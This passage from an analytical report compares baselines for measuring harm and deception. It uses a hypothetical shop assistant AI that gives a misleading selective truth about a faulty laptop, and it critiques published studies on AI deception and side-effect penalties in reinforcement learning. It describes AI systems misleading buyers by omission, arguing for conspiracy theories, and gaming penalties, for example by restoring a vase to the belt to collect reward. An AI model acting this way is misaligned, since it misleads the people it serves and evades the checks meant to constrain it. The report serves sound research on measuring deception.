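| Lie | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0 |

The selective truth adds an error of 0.2 compared with silence, 0.9 compared with disclosure and none compared with the lie. If the lie is the default, the selective truth has a benefit of 0.08. The figure for silence assumes the buyer doesn't take silence as good news. Whether the assistant also deceived the buyer depends on its intention, which these figures don't measure.

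An error of 0.2 may or may not change what the buyer does. A buyer who accepts only a fault risk below 20 percent would refuse the laptop after silence but buy it after the selective truth. A buyer whose limit is 40 percent would buy it in both cases. The graded measure gives 0.2 for both buyers. Under the yes-or-no definition of belief that Ward and colleagues use, however, the second buyer already believed after silence that the laptop was sound, so the selective truth only sustained that belief.

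An incomplete answer can also improve a belief. Another buyer trusts the brand and would put the probability of a fault at 0.05 if the assistant said nothing. The assistant mentions that the laptop "runs a little warm", which raises the probability to 0.2. The buyer's error is then 0.15 lower than after silence, but 0.8 higher than after disclosure. With disclosure as the default, the hint therefore looks almost as bad as the selective truth, even though the hint made its listener's belief more accurate and the selective truth made its listener's belief less accurate.

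The same hint might reassure the first buyer, who had feared something worse than a warm laptop, and lower their probability from 0.3 to 0.2. If half of the shop's customers resemble each buyer, the hint has an average benefit of 0.075 and an average harm of 0.05 compared with silence. Suppose the assistant must choose between the hint and silence, and penalizes harm as Richens and colleagues propose. With silence as the default, it says nothing if its harm aversion is above 0.5. With disclosure as the default, it always gives the hint, because silence leaves the two buyers with a slightly larger average error (0.825 instead of 0.8).

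Another difficulty is that averaging over laptops can make an uninformative statement seem to leave buyers better informed. Suppose 30 percent of the shop's laptops are faulty, but all the laptops start up normally, and the assistant says so about each. The statement carries no information about the fault, but it still lowers each buyer's estimated probability of a fault from 0.3 to 0.1. The error rises by 0.2 for the faulty laptops and falls by 0.2 for the sound ones. Because most are sound, the average error falls from 0.42 to 0.34.

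This happens because the measure rewards anyone who becomes more confident in the more likely answer. If we square the errors before averaging, the average rises from 0.21 to 0.25, which is more sensible. Keeping harm and benefit separate also reveals the problem, since the reassurance has an expected harm of 0.06 and an expected benefit of 0.14.

### A default level of accuracy

To apply the definition by Beckers and colleagues, let the buyer's utility be the probability they give to the fault, which equals one minus their error. The default utility is then a level of accuracy below which a belief can count as harmed. With a default of 0.5, the selective truth scores 0.4 and silence scores 0.2. With a default of 0.3, they score 0.2 and 0.

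A default of 0.5 would mean that the buyer should at least be undecided about the fault. A default of 0.3 makes sense if 30 percent of such laptops are faulty, because a sensible buyer with no information about this one would put the chance of a fault at 0.3. The 0.3 default gives the same scores as using silence as the default action, and a default of 1 gives the same scores as using disclosure.

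These scores also depend on the assistant being able to disclose the fault. If the shop's software prevents it from mentioning faults, the best alternative to the selective truth is silence. The shop then makes its assistant look less harmful by taking away its ability to be honest. With a default of 0.5, the score for the selective truth falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the score for silence falls from 0.2 to 0.

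If disclosure is possible and the default is 0.5, the definition also assigns a harm of 0.3 to the hint that the laptop runs warm, even though the hint made the trusting buyer's belief more accurate. Silence would have had a harm of 0.45, so an assistant that minimized harm would still prefer the hint to silence.

### When another source would have misled the buyer

Suppose the shop's website displays a message that the laptop started up normally, but only if the assistant hasn't said so. If the assistant had kept quiet, the buyer would have read the message and still ended up at 0.1. The but-for comparison with silence therefore gives an added error of 0. If we hold fixed that the website displayed nothing, silence would have left the buyer at 0.3, so the added error is 0.2.

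This case has the same structure as the one in which Alice robs Bob before Eve can. The assistant's answer is an actual cause of the buyer's error being 0.9 rather than 0.7. With a default utility of 0.3, Beckers and colleagues' definition also gives a harm of 0.2.

If the website would have displayed the lie when the assistant stayed silent, silence would have left the buyer with an error of 0.98. Compared with silence, the assistant's selective truth then has a total effect of a 0.08 benefit, although its direct effect is still a harm of 0.2. Similarly, the thief who took one dollar before someone else could take two harmed the victim directly but left them better off overall.

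The result is different again if the website displays its message regardless of the assistant's answer and either message is enough to reassure the buyer. Removing the assistant's answer now changes nothing, and we can't hold the website's message fixed as unsent because the site did send it. The two messages jointly cause the extra 0.2, but neither adds anything when the other is present. With disclosure as the default, the selective truth adds 0.9 whatever the website does, provided the buyer believes the assistant, because disclosure would have left no error.

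### Published measures of false belief

Researchers who measure deception in conversations have made similar choices of baseline. In 2024, Abdulhai and colleagues defined deception as the listener's *regret*, which is how much better the listener would have done by acting on their earlier beliefs. Positive regret means that the speaker was deceptive, negative regret that the speaker was altruistic, and zero that the speaker was neutral. (The printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the signs.)

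The baseline is having no conversation with the speaker. When regret is measured by the accuracy of beliefs, it is 0.2 for the laptop assistant's selective truth and −0.15 for the hint to the trusting buyer, which makes the hint altruistic. Silence always has a regret of 0 (own calculation).

The listener's reward can represent the accuracy of their beliefs, how well they do at their task, or both. In a study, 50 participants rated how deceptive a speaker was in three situations: selling a house, giving nutrition advice and making small talk with a colleague. For the house, their ratings correlated at 0.67 with regret about beliefs and 0.34 with regret about the task. For nutrition, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.17. A combination of the two correlated more strongly with the ratings in all three situations, reaching 0.70 for the house, but the researchers used regression to learn how to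 combine them, which gives the combination an advantage.

In 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues proposed *belief misalignment* for longer conversations between language models. Let $\phi$ list the true answers to several yes-or-no questions, such as whether a house has a garage, and let $b^0$ and $b^n$ be the listener's beliefs before the conversation and after the speaker's $n$ messages. The measure is

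$$R=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b^n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b^0\rVert_1\Big).$$

The double bars add up the errors across all the questions. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth than they started. Dividing by $n$ makes the score an average per message, so a speaker could lower a positive score by adding harmless chat. The laptop assistant's selective truth scores 0.2 if it is the only message but 0.02 if it is one of ten messages (own calculation).

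The paper compares belief misalignment with an older measure it calls *deceptive regret*, which adds up how much the listener's beliefs change after each message, in either direction. In one example, a house seller answers every question truthfully, and the buyer goes from two false beliefs to none. Belief misalignment is −0.67, which correctly shows an improvement, but deceptive regret is 2, near the top of its usual range. A measure that uses the listener's earlier beliefs as its baseline, without checking whether they were true, will count teaching as deception.

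Using the earlier belief also makes omissions hard to detect. In another example, a charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and lacks the dedicated team that the donor imagines. The belief misalignment score is 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues present as evidence that the measure detects deception by omission. But their record shows that the donor already held both false beliefs before the conversation. The omissions left those beliefs unchanged and so added nothing to the score.

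The whole score comes from two other changes in the donor's beliefs after the last message. The donor starts to believe that the charity has high administrative costs, which is false in this example, and stops believing that it plans to open a community kitchen, which is true (own calculation). The second change looks more like a mistake by the language model that estimates the donor's beliefs, since the worker had spent most of the conversation describing the kitchen. If the baseline were full disclosure, the two omissions would have counted.

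A third example is close to the one about the faulty laptop. A support agent never tells a direct lie but leaves a customer falsely believing that a laptop is light, has a long battery life and has a touchscreen. The customer's other two beliefs are true. The paper reports a misalignment of 0.6, the proportion of the five beliefs that are false. That figure would compare the customer's beliefs with the truth, not with what the customer believed before.

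The formula gives a different answer, which depends on the customer's initial beliefs. If those beliefs were all correct, three new errors over the agent's seven messages would give a score of 0.43. If the customer had assumed from the start that the laptop had every feature they wanted, the score would be 0 (own calculation). The paper doesn't report what the customer initially believed.

The choice of zero also affects the main results. Abdulhai and colleagues rescale their scores to run from 0 to 1, without giving the formula. Raw scores for the house-selling task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling mapped that range linearly onto 0 to 1, a conversation that left the buyer's accuracy unchanged would score 0.67. The task's average score was 0.42, which would mean that conversations made buyers' beliefs more accurate on average (own calculation).

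The same problem affects the paper's finding that further training reduced deception by 77.6 percent, from a score of 0.49 for a standard model to 0.11 for the trained one. That percentage is correct only if the most informative conversation counts as zero deception. Compared with no change, both models made buyers more accurate, and the gain from the trained model was about three times as large (own calculation). The training still helped, but "less deceptive" may be a misleading description of what it achieved.

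Comparing the same model under different instructions avoids this problem, because the difference between two scores doesn't depend on where zero is. On the house-selling task, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.42 with ordinary instructions, 0.30 when told to be honest and 0.39 when told to lie. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68, 0.75 and 0.47, so it was most misleading when told to be honest and least misleading when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training may override the instruction to lie, and that models told to be truthful may add too many caveats. A model told to be honest may therefore be a poor stand-in for an honest policy.

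The paper's best-known figure is that models deceive in about 26 percent of their messages. This matches the average, across the four tasks, of how often another language model with access to the facts rated a message deceptive (own calculation), so it doesn't measure anyone's beliefs. That judge missed the deception by both the charity worker and the laptop agent, whose messages it rated as not deceptive at all.

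Human ratings don't clearly show which measure is best. Twenty people rated 60 conversations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.74 with deceptive regret, a small gap for so few conversations. A measure that can give an honest seller a high score for deception correlated surprisingly well with the ratings, which suggests that few of the conversations resembled that example.

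All these measures require someone to know the truth or the listener's beliefs. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives the listener a comparison that requires neither. The listening agent predicts how each kind of opponent it can model would behave, and flags the actual opponent if it behaves differently. The agent can then act defensively, for example by leaving the game, without identifying how the opponent is deceiving it. In two simulated games, this led to fairer results and less exploitation. But the baseline depends on what the listener expects, so a buyer who expects every shop assistant to say that a laptop starts up normally would notice nothing unusual when one says it.

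### Experiments on readers

Experiments with people can replace an imagined baseline with a group who read something else. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system told them whether the headline was true, and they could revise their answer. A randomly chosen half received only this verdict, and the others also received an explanation. Everyone saw a mixture of correct and incorrect verdicts. The researchers call the incorrect ones deceptive whatever the AI's intention. Because these verdicts are false, they are closer to the laptop lie than to the selective truth.

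*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the study, includes the full regression results and data from another 610 people who rated trivia statements. The table compares a deceptive explanation with three alternatives, using this report's own calculations from those results.

| Alternative | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Belief in false trivia |
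|---|---|---|---|
| Honest explanation | +1.03 | −1.41 | +1.20 |
| Correct verdict alone | +0.96 | −1.26 | +1.18 |
| Incorrect verdict alone | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.01 |

A deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by about a quarter of the scale compared with an honest explanation, but by only a quarter of a point compared with an incorrect verdict alone, so most of the effect came from the verdict. For trivia, the explanation had no effect beyond that of the verdict.

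The 2024 paper describes the effect of adding a deceptive explanation as 0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones. Those figures are interaction terms from the regression, which measure differences between effects. Comparing deceptive explanations directly with incorrect verdicts alone gives 0.25 for false headlines and −0.25 for true ones.

Every participant in Danry and colleagues' study received AI feedback, so the closest baseline to silence is each participant's first rating, made before the feedback. They report that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after a deceptive explanation than before any feedback. They also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. For false headlines, deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.68 points on average and honest ones by 0.39.

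But participants started at about 2 on these headlines, already leaning towards the truth. An honest explanation could lower the rating by only about 1 point, while a deceptive one could raise it by about 3. Honest explanations achieved about 39 percent of the possible change, and deceptive ones about 23 percent. For true headlines, deceptive explanations still achieved more of the possible change, at roughly 41 percent compared with 32 percent for honest ones (own calculation, with starting points estimated from the published averages).

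A more recent experiment comes closer to testing a selective truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to talk with an AI that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check found that 91 percent of the theories were false, so people whose belief rose had usually become less accurate.

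In one of the four studies, with 818 participants, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Under this restriction, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 4.55 points, while arguing against it lowered belief by 10.98 points. In a separate study that left the AI free to lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points. With these results, we can judge the restricted argument against the same three alternatives as the selective truth about the laptop.

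| Alternative to the restricted argument | Closest laptop answer | Difference in belief |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's earlier belief | Silence | +4.55 |
| An accurate argument against the theory | Disclosure | +15.53 |
| An unrestricted argument for the theory | Lie | −7.35 |

The last two differences were calculated for this report, and the last is less reliable because it compares people from separately recruited samples. In the fact-check, 5.9 percent of the restricted argument's claims were rated false. A typical conversation contained about 12 checkable claims, which works out to roughly seven false claims in every ten conversations (also calculated for this report), so selective truths may not account for the whole 4.55 points.

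Costello and colleagues did not include a group that had no conversation, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in belief when people discussed an unrelated topic with an AI. Participants' beliefs before the conversation are therefore a reasonable substitute for what they would have believed if the AI had said nothing, provided they would have behaved like the participants in those earlier experiments.

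The earlier belief has one advantage over the other two baselines because the researchers recorded it for every participant, so they can see who moved towards the theory and who moved away. They have only averages for the comparison with the accurate counterargument, as in the medical trials. On that comparison, the average harm is at least 15.53 points (own calculation).

The result also depends on when we measure belief. After the conversations promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points and then fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. Someone who compared only the first and last ratings would conclude that being misled and then corrected had made these participants better informed.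 Participants who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, so by that comparison the misled group was still 6.3 points worse off (own calculation).

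## Proposals for choosing the baseline

Judging the laptop assistant's selective truth requires choosing a baseline, such as silence or disclosure, and no definition of harm determines which one to use. Richens and colleagues call this freedom to choose "a feature rather than a fault", and Beckers and colleagues say the same of their default utility. In 2026, Beckers and colleagues still listed the factors that determine the default as a subject for future research.

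But if a definition accepts any baseline, both sides of a dispute can use it to support their case. The hospital and the family who disagree about the overlooked tumour can each choose a baseline, apply the same formula and get the answer they want. Medical researchers also choose a comparison, but normally before they know the results, whereas people arguing about harm usually know which baseline would favour them.

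This objection is slightly overstated. In a single setting, with no other variables held fixed, harm is how far the outcome falls short of the default. Changing the default can change whether an outcome counts as harmful, but it can't make the better of two outcomes the more harmful one. The lie about the laptop adds at least as much error as the selective truth, whichever answer is the default (own calculation). People who can't agree on a baseline can therefore still agree on which answer was worse for a particular buyer, though not on whether there was any harm, which a court often needs to know.

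### Questions, duties and expectations

One rule is to use whichever baseline the question about harm implies, as Richens and colleagues did for the four patients who died. This rule gives no clear answer when the question's wording fits two baselines. For the doctor who followed the guidelines by giving treatment 2, Richens and colleagues admit that treatment 2 is a tempting default, but they use "no treatment" as the baseline because of how they read the question.

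Applied to an AI's answer, this rule allows almost any baseline, depending on the question asked. "Did the answer mislead the buyer?" suggests silence as the baseline, "Did the assistant hide the fault?" suggests disclosure, and "Was it worse than what other shops say?" suggests the customary reply. The rule also doesn't help a designer who has to build a harm penalty into a system before anyone has asked a question.

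Another proposal compares the act with what the agent had a duty to do. This gives the right result in the golf clubs example, and also when a neighbour promises to water someone's plants and then doesn't. But if the agent's main duty is to avoid harm, the definition of harm is circular. It also implies that no one who does their duty causes harm, including a doctor whose standard prescription causes a rare allergic reaction. For an AI selling laptops, the baseline would be disclosure if sellers must report known faults, and perhaps silence if buyers are responsible for finding them.

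What the other person could expect often matches what the agent owed, but not always. A waiter may reasonably expect a tip that the diner has no duty to leave. Expectations also depend on when we measure them. Richens and colleagues mention a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. Nobody can expect to win a jackpot, so the theft leaves the winner with less than expected only if we measure expectations after the draw. Expectations are easy to lower, too. If a shop's assistant never mentions faults, regular customers will learn not to expect it to, and its usual evasive reply will become the baseline.

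One way to prevent such manoeuvres is to agree on the baseline in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes insurance that prices an AI agent's actions by comparing them with a safe default. The contract specifies this default, so the agent's operator can't wait to see the price and then choose the default that makes it lowest. The priced effects can include messages to third parties, such as the laptop buyer. The insurer and operator still have to decide what the default should be, and the buyer has no say in it.

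### The best alternative and the closest one

Comparing an act with the best available alternative requires no theory of duty or custom. It gives sensible results when the agent could easily have avoided the damage, but it counts every missed opportunity to help as harm. Beckers and colleagues therefore cap the comparison at a default utility.

The best answer about the laptop is full disclosure if only the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs matters, but it could be a lie if the buyer's welfare matters. For example, if an honest warning would make the buyer go to another shop and buy an even worse laptop, the warning would be harmful by this rule.

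*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes whichever of two actions does worse on average as the baseline. The other action harms anyone who would have been better off under the baseline. This rule gives the familiar harm rates of 0 and 10 percent when each of Richens and colleagues' two treatments is compared with no treatment. When the treatments are compared with each other, they tie, so neither is the baseline. Withholding either treatment never counts as harmful, because no treatment does worse on average and is therefore the baseline (own calculation).

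This choice of baseline is reasonable for a system deciding whether to adopt an apparently better policy, since the danger is that the improvement will hurt some people. It is unsuitable for judging a negligent doctor or the laptop assistant. When the laptop is faulty, the selective truth leaves buyers less well informed than silence, so it becomes the baseline and the definition assigns it no harm.

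One proposed baseline is the closest alternative, meaning what the agent would have done otherwise. The philosophers Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg rely on this comparison in the case of the Joker, who sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes but would otherwise have sprayed both. If Batman's utility is 2 when the Joker leaves him alone, 1 when he sprays one eye and 0 when he sprays both, the attack is a benefit of 1 compared with the closest alternative but a harm of 1 compared with leaving Batman alone (own calculation). Under this rule, an attack therefore looks better if the attacker would otherwise have done something worse.

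It is also unclear what makes an alternative close. If closeness depends on the number of eyes sprayed, spraying one eye is equally close to spraying neither and spraying both. The same problem arises with Barney, who took pill A without pill B and was partially cured. Carlson and colleagues treat taking both pills as the closest alternative to taking one, which makes Barney's choice look harmful because both pills would have cured him completely. Beckers and colleagues instead compare his choice with not taking pill A, which would have left him uncured.

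Comparing an act with its closest alternative shows how much difference the act made. If Suzy hadn't stolen the coconut cake that made her ill, for example, she might have bought it and fallen ill anyway. For a language model, the closest alternative could be the answer it would give if we ran it again with the same prompt. But an assistant that usually lies would then get credit for a selective truth, because that answer would probably be compared with a lie.

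### The list of available actions

Even with a fixed default, people can reach different verdicts if they disagree about what the agent could have done. In one example, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin considers the rescue harmful because Veronica could have saved Betty without breaking her arm. Beckers and colleagues think reasonable people can disagree about whether that was possible.

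Suppose Betty's utility is 0 if she drowns, 1 if she survives with a broken arm and 2 if she survives unhurt. The table applies Beckers and colleagues' formula to Veronica's rescue and to the alternative of leaving Betty in the river (own calculation).

| Was a rescue without injury possible? | Default utility | Harm of the rescue that broke her arm | Harm of leaving her to drown |
|---|---|---|---|
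| No | Unhurt (2) | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Unhurt (2) | 1 | 2 |
| No | Drowning (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Drowning (0) | 0 | 0 |

If the default is that Betty is unhurt, the rescue becomes harmful as soon as we add a safer rescue to Veronica's options. If the default is that Betty drowns, even leaving her to drown is harmless when Veronica could easily have saved her. The drowning default gives a sensible verdict on the rescuer, but it would give a terrible one on someone who walked past.

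The list is especially hard to draw up for a language model, because it can produce any sentence. An assistant with no information about the motherboard could still write "The motherboard is faulty." If we count that as an available answer, every gap in the assistant's knowledge becomes a failure to disclose. A more sensible list would include only answers the assistant had some reason to give, but someone then has to decide what counts as a reason.

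### What is normal

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss a homeowner who goes on holiday during hot, dry weather. The neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. They would have survived if the weather had been different or the neighbour had watered them, so by the but-for test both the weather and the neighbour's inaction caused their death. Some philosophers nevertheless count only the weather as a cause.

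To represent such judgements, Halpern and Hitchcock add an ordering of possible worlds, from more to less normal, to the causal model. The ordering doesn't have to rank every pair. A world in which the supposed cause is absent and the flowers survive can show that it was a cause only if that world is at least as normal as the actual one. If neighbours don't usually water each other's flowers, a world in which this neighbour does so is less normal than the actual one, so the neighbour's inaction isn't a cause. A promise to water them could reverse the ordering and make the inaction a cause.

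The ordering also makes causation a matter of degree. Halpern and Hitchcock use the term *witness* for a world that shows something to be a cause, and they rank causes by how normal their most normal witness is. People can therefore agree on all the equations but disagree about which cause matters most.

We could turn this into a rule for harm by comparing an act with the most normal alternative. Such a rule can distinguish the golf clubs case from the tip case, even though both have the same equations. It also has an advantage over choosing a default for each case, because the same normality ordering has to work for many cases. Someone who adjusts the ordering to win one dispute may lose another.

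"Normal" can mean either common or right. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) points out that Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering covers both meanings, which they distinguish only informally in their examples. The two meanings conflict whenever bad behaviour is common. Suppose shops customarily say that a faulty laptop "started up normally this morning". If "normal" means common, this selective truth is the baseline, so saying it adds no error. If "normal" means what a good seller would do, the baseline may be disclosure, and the same answer adds an error of 0.9 (own calculation).

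Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open which norms should count. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they accept that normality makes actual causation partly subjective but see no problem with this, because the causal model still represents an objective core. This is a good defence when people disagree about the equations, but it helps less with the overlooked tumour, where the hospital and the family already agree that a human would probably have found it.

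Some evidence suggests that people judge outcomes against what is usual in a given context. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Francesco Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently in a "low-value" and a "high-value" context, even though the possible payments and their probabilities were the same. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the context changed people's default utility, while Rigoli and colleagues attribute the result to a change in the utility function itself. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations. They also don't show which default a designer should use, because they only measure how people choose.

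### Doing nothing

Researchers who study the side effects of AI actions have tested baselines more systematically than anyone working on harm. Their systems learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries to maximize a numerical reward. To discourage an agent from breaking things on the way to its goal, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

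$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and $\beta$ determines how much that difference matters. The researchers compared three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
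- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

In one simulation, an agent walked through a restaurant where a conveyor belt was carrying sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer ate the sushi, the starting state could not be restored. When that state was the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt under two of the three measures of difference the researchers tried. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under several versions of the inaction baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

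Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase, on a scale from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour). With the badly chosen baselines, the penalty reduced both scores to 0, causing the kind of damage it was meant to prevent.

Stepwise inaction avoided both problems, so the researchers recommended it. Two years later, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) showed that it has a different problem. For example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the door is closed. If the penalty covers future effects, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to close the door. The researchers then recommended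 using inaction from the start of the task as the baseline.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's food | Saves the vase | Closes the door |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves the food alone | Can save the vase, then put it back | Closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the food alone | Saves the vase | Leaves the door open |

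(The entry for the starting state and the front door is an own calculation. The others come from the two papers.)

In a post that Flo summarized for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Krakovna describes a trade-off in which a baseline that stops the agent from undoing its achievements also removes its reason to clean up after itself. Krakovna suggests rewarding the agent only while the task remains done, so that it would lose its reward by putting the vase back. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field still needs a new baseline.

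Doing nothing isn't always safe. If an AI is driving on a motorway, doing nothing will probably cause a crash. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, a car on a winding road is always about to crash if its AI does nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives the AI no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Krakovna answers such worries by saying that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen, and is meant to avoid blaming the agent for events it didn't cause. This is reasonable for side effects, but as a rule for harm it would clear anyone who did nothing, including a negligent doctor who failed to act.

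The three baselines have close equivalents in a conversation. The starting state is what the buyer believed beforehand. An assistant that avoided any change from that belief would have a reason to keep the buyer away from an accurate review, much as the agent kept the sushi from the customer. The inaction baseline is what the buyer would have believed if the assistant had stayed silent throughout the conversation. If the assistant were rewarded for disclosing the fault but continually penalized for any difference from this baseline, it could disclose the fault to earn the reward and then play it down to reduce the penalty.

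Stepwise inaction means staying silent instead of sending the latest message. The selective truth raises the buyer's error from 0.7 to 0.9, and the assistant is penalized once for the extra 0.2. After that, silence leaves the error at 0.9, so the assistant has nothing to gain by correcting it. If the baseline were silence from the start, the assistant would be penalized for the 0.2 at every step until it corrected the buyer's belief (own calculation).

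Researchers already use a similar baseline for AI systems that advise experts. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that give an expert a set of likely answers, and compares the result with what the expert would have decided alone. By this measure, the system can do harm only when the expert would have been right without it. The designer sets a limit on the average harm and looks for versions of the system that stay below it. This sensibly checks whether advice makes experts' decisions worse, but it can't detect a system that withholds information the expert needed.

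### Dropping the concept of harm

The philosopher Ben Bradley would abandon the search for the right baseline. In a 2012 paper that Beckers and colleagues quote, he calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposes replacing it with better-behaved notions. He considers two problems with the counterfactual account especially serious. It fails when a backup would have caused the same loss, and it can't distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them.

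Beckers and colleagues reply that actual causes solve the first problem and a default utility solves the second. Richens and colleagues also think a formal causal analysis can resolve both. The first reply is more convincing, because the causal model can show that the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could. The second depends on someone choosing a suitable default for each case. If a concept needs a different default for golf clubs than for tips, and nobody can give a general reason why, Bradley still seems right to call it a jumble.

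Beckers and colleagues also give a practical reply: designers of automated systems need an exact definition of harm, because those systems lack the informal understanding that people can rely on. The European Commission's proposal for an AI law mentioned harm more than 25 times, and the Commission reported that stakeholders wanted a definition. The need for exactness is a good reason to write definitions, but it doesn't show that they must all describe the same thing.

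In practice, Richens and colleagues are closer to Bradley than they appear. Their definition gives a precise quantity, such as the loss compared with no treatment, once someone has specified the default action and the causal paths. This is the kind of well-behaved notion Bradley wanted. Sawant and Stensrud go further by replacing individual counterfactuals with differences in expected utility. A regulator could similarly require the laptop shop to measure how much error its assistant's answers add compared with full disclosure, without deciding whether that error counts as harm.
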